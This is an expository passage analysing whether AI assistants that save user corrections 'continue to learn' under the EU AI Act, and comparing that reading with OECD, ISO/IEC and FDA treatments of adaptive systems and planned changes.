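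Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to systems that "continue to learn" on the market don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Recital 128 puts "learn" in quotation marks, as Brown and colleagues sometimes did, and explains it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

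That explanation mentions neither weights nor training. An assistant that saves a recruiter's preference and applies it to later applicants automatically adapts how it ranks them, so it seems to continue to learn in the recital's sense. The assistant without a memory also adapts, but only until the conversation ends. "Continue to learn" more naturally suggests changes that carry over between uses, though the Act doesn't set a minimum duration.

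A change that the vendor foresaw isn't a substantial modification, whether or not it is learning. The vendor could state in the first assessment that corrections may change how much experience counts relative to education, and show that the system still meets the requirements across the range of those changes. Saving the note about shop experience would then need no new assessment. But a note such as "prefers people who left school after 2015" would in effect rank applicants by age. If the vendor had not foreseen such notes, and they made the system less compliant, they could amount to a substantial modification.

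CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, reads the provisions in a similar way. It says that changes that come from user interactions can avoid a new assessment if the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Its list of changes that might affect compliance extends beyond weights to new data sources and revised system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. In one of its examples, a personnel department adjusts a ranking system's scoring and shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

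Planning a change doesn't guarantee that it is harmless, either. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making its estimates more accurate. Although nobody has modified the alarm system, it may now do worse, because its vendor validated it on the old estimates.

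It also matters who made the change. According to CERRE, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the recruiter types a rule into the memory file herself, the retailer looks like the one modifying the system. If the assistant writes the rule after watching her correct it, responsibility is less clear. De Houwer and Hughes draw a similar distinction between programming a system and letting it learn, but here the distinction could determine who pays for a new assessment. CERRE finds a similar gap in the rules for agents, whose effective purpose can emerge from what they do without anyone choosing it. The Commission has to publish guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and it was still preparing them in June 2026.

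Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Such feedback loops can occur without any change to the model's weights. For example, the assistant might rank applicants with shop experience first, and the recruiter might read only the top few applications. If the assistant then took her choices as confirmation of its note, the preference would get stronger each month. A milder version can occur within one conversation, because the model's context includes its own earlier rankings.

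If the assistant with a memory continues to learn in the Act's sense, the vendor has to design against this loop, perhaps by limiting what the assistant may save or having it show the recruiter some applicants in random order. If it doesn't, this duty doesn't apply, although the general duty to make the system robust still does. Because the protection is needed in both cases, the Commission has good reason to interpret "continue to learn" broadly. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions more generally.

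The Commission has also issued guidelines on general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build such assistants. These guidelines tie change much more closely to training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission generally presumes that a modification is significant enough to create a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The recruiter's corrections and the saved note use no training compute, so by this measure they would not create a new model, however many accumulated. Test-time training would use some, but far less than a third.

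### The OECD, ISO and the FDA

The EU's definition closely resembles one the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, approved in November 2023. In the OECD's version, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", which makes adaptiveness a matter of degree. The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum associates adaptiveness with systems that keep evolving after initial development and change their behavior through contact with data. Its examples are speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice and a personalized music recommender. A recommender can work by keeping a record of what someone has played, much as the assistant keeps its note. The OECD's definition serves only its own recommendation on AI, so the definition places no duty on the vendor.

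The international standard vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC (2022), uses a narrower term, continuous learning, which it defines as incremental training while a system is in operation. If training means fitting parameters, as in the AI Act's definition of training data, neither assistant does this. The vocabulary defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and the Commission's guidelines quote a note that a premise can be a fact, a rule or raw data. The recruiter's corrections could be premises in this sense, which would make the assistant's response to them inference rather than learning.

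SIST (2025), Slovenia's standards body, has circulated a draft amendment on generative AI that has separate terms for working with prompts. Prompt engineering means writing instructions that guide a model toward a desired output. Retrieval-augmented generation means combining a model with relevant data from outside it, which roughly describes an assistant that looks up its notes. Neither description refers to learning. An engineer using this vocabulary would say that the assistant with a memory retrieves information, while a lawyer following Recital 128 might say that it continues to learn.

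In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a plan for later changes, called a predetermined change control plan, with its first application to market the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that once the FDA has authorized the planned changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new marketing application, which may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA finalized its guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

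The FDA's guidance doesn't cover a recruitment assistant, so suppose the vendor adapts the product to sort photographs of skin by urgency, and a dermatologist corrects it. The table applies the FDA's approach to this medical version and the other two approaches to the recruitment assistant.

| Text | Corrections within one conversation | A saved note | Duty for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Arguably adaptive, since behavior changes through contact with data | Adaptive, much like the music recommender | None |
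| ISO/IEC 22989 | Not continuous learning, because no training takes place | The same, though it resembles retrieval-augmented generation | None, unless a contract or law requires the standard |
| FDA guidance | Probably not a modification, because the manufacturer has changed nothing | Unclear; a plan could describe what the device may save and how the manufacturer will check the effects | To keep to an authorized plan, or apply again if a change outside it requires that |

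The answers in the FDA row are an interpretation of guidance on changes made by manufacturers, which doesn't fit well with a device that rewrites its own notes at every hospital. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* describes the benefit of a plan as avoiding a new application for each change it covers. Because a device that saves notes every day would make thousands of small changes, the manufacturer would have to describe the kinds of note in advance rather than each note.

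Both the EU and the FDA give legal weight to whether someone foresaw a change. This makes sense for regulators, who can examine a foreseen change before it affects an applicant or a patient. In psychology, foresight doesn't affect whether a change counts as learning. A rat's fear of a tone is learned even if the experimenter predicted it. Two vendors could sell identical assistants that save the same note after the same three corrections, and only the vendor that hadn't planned for this might need a new assessment, even though either both assistants learned the recruiter's preference or neither did.
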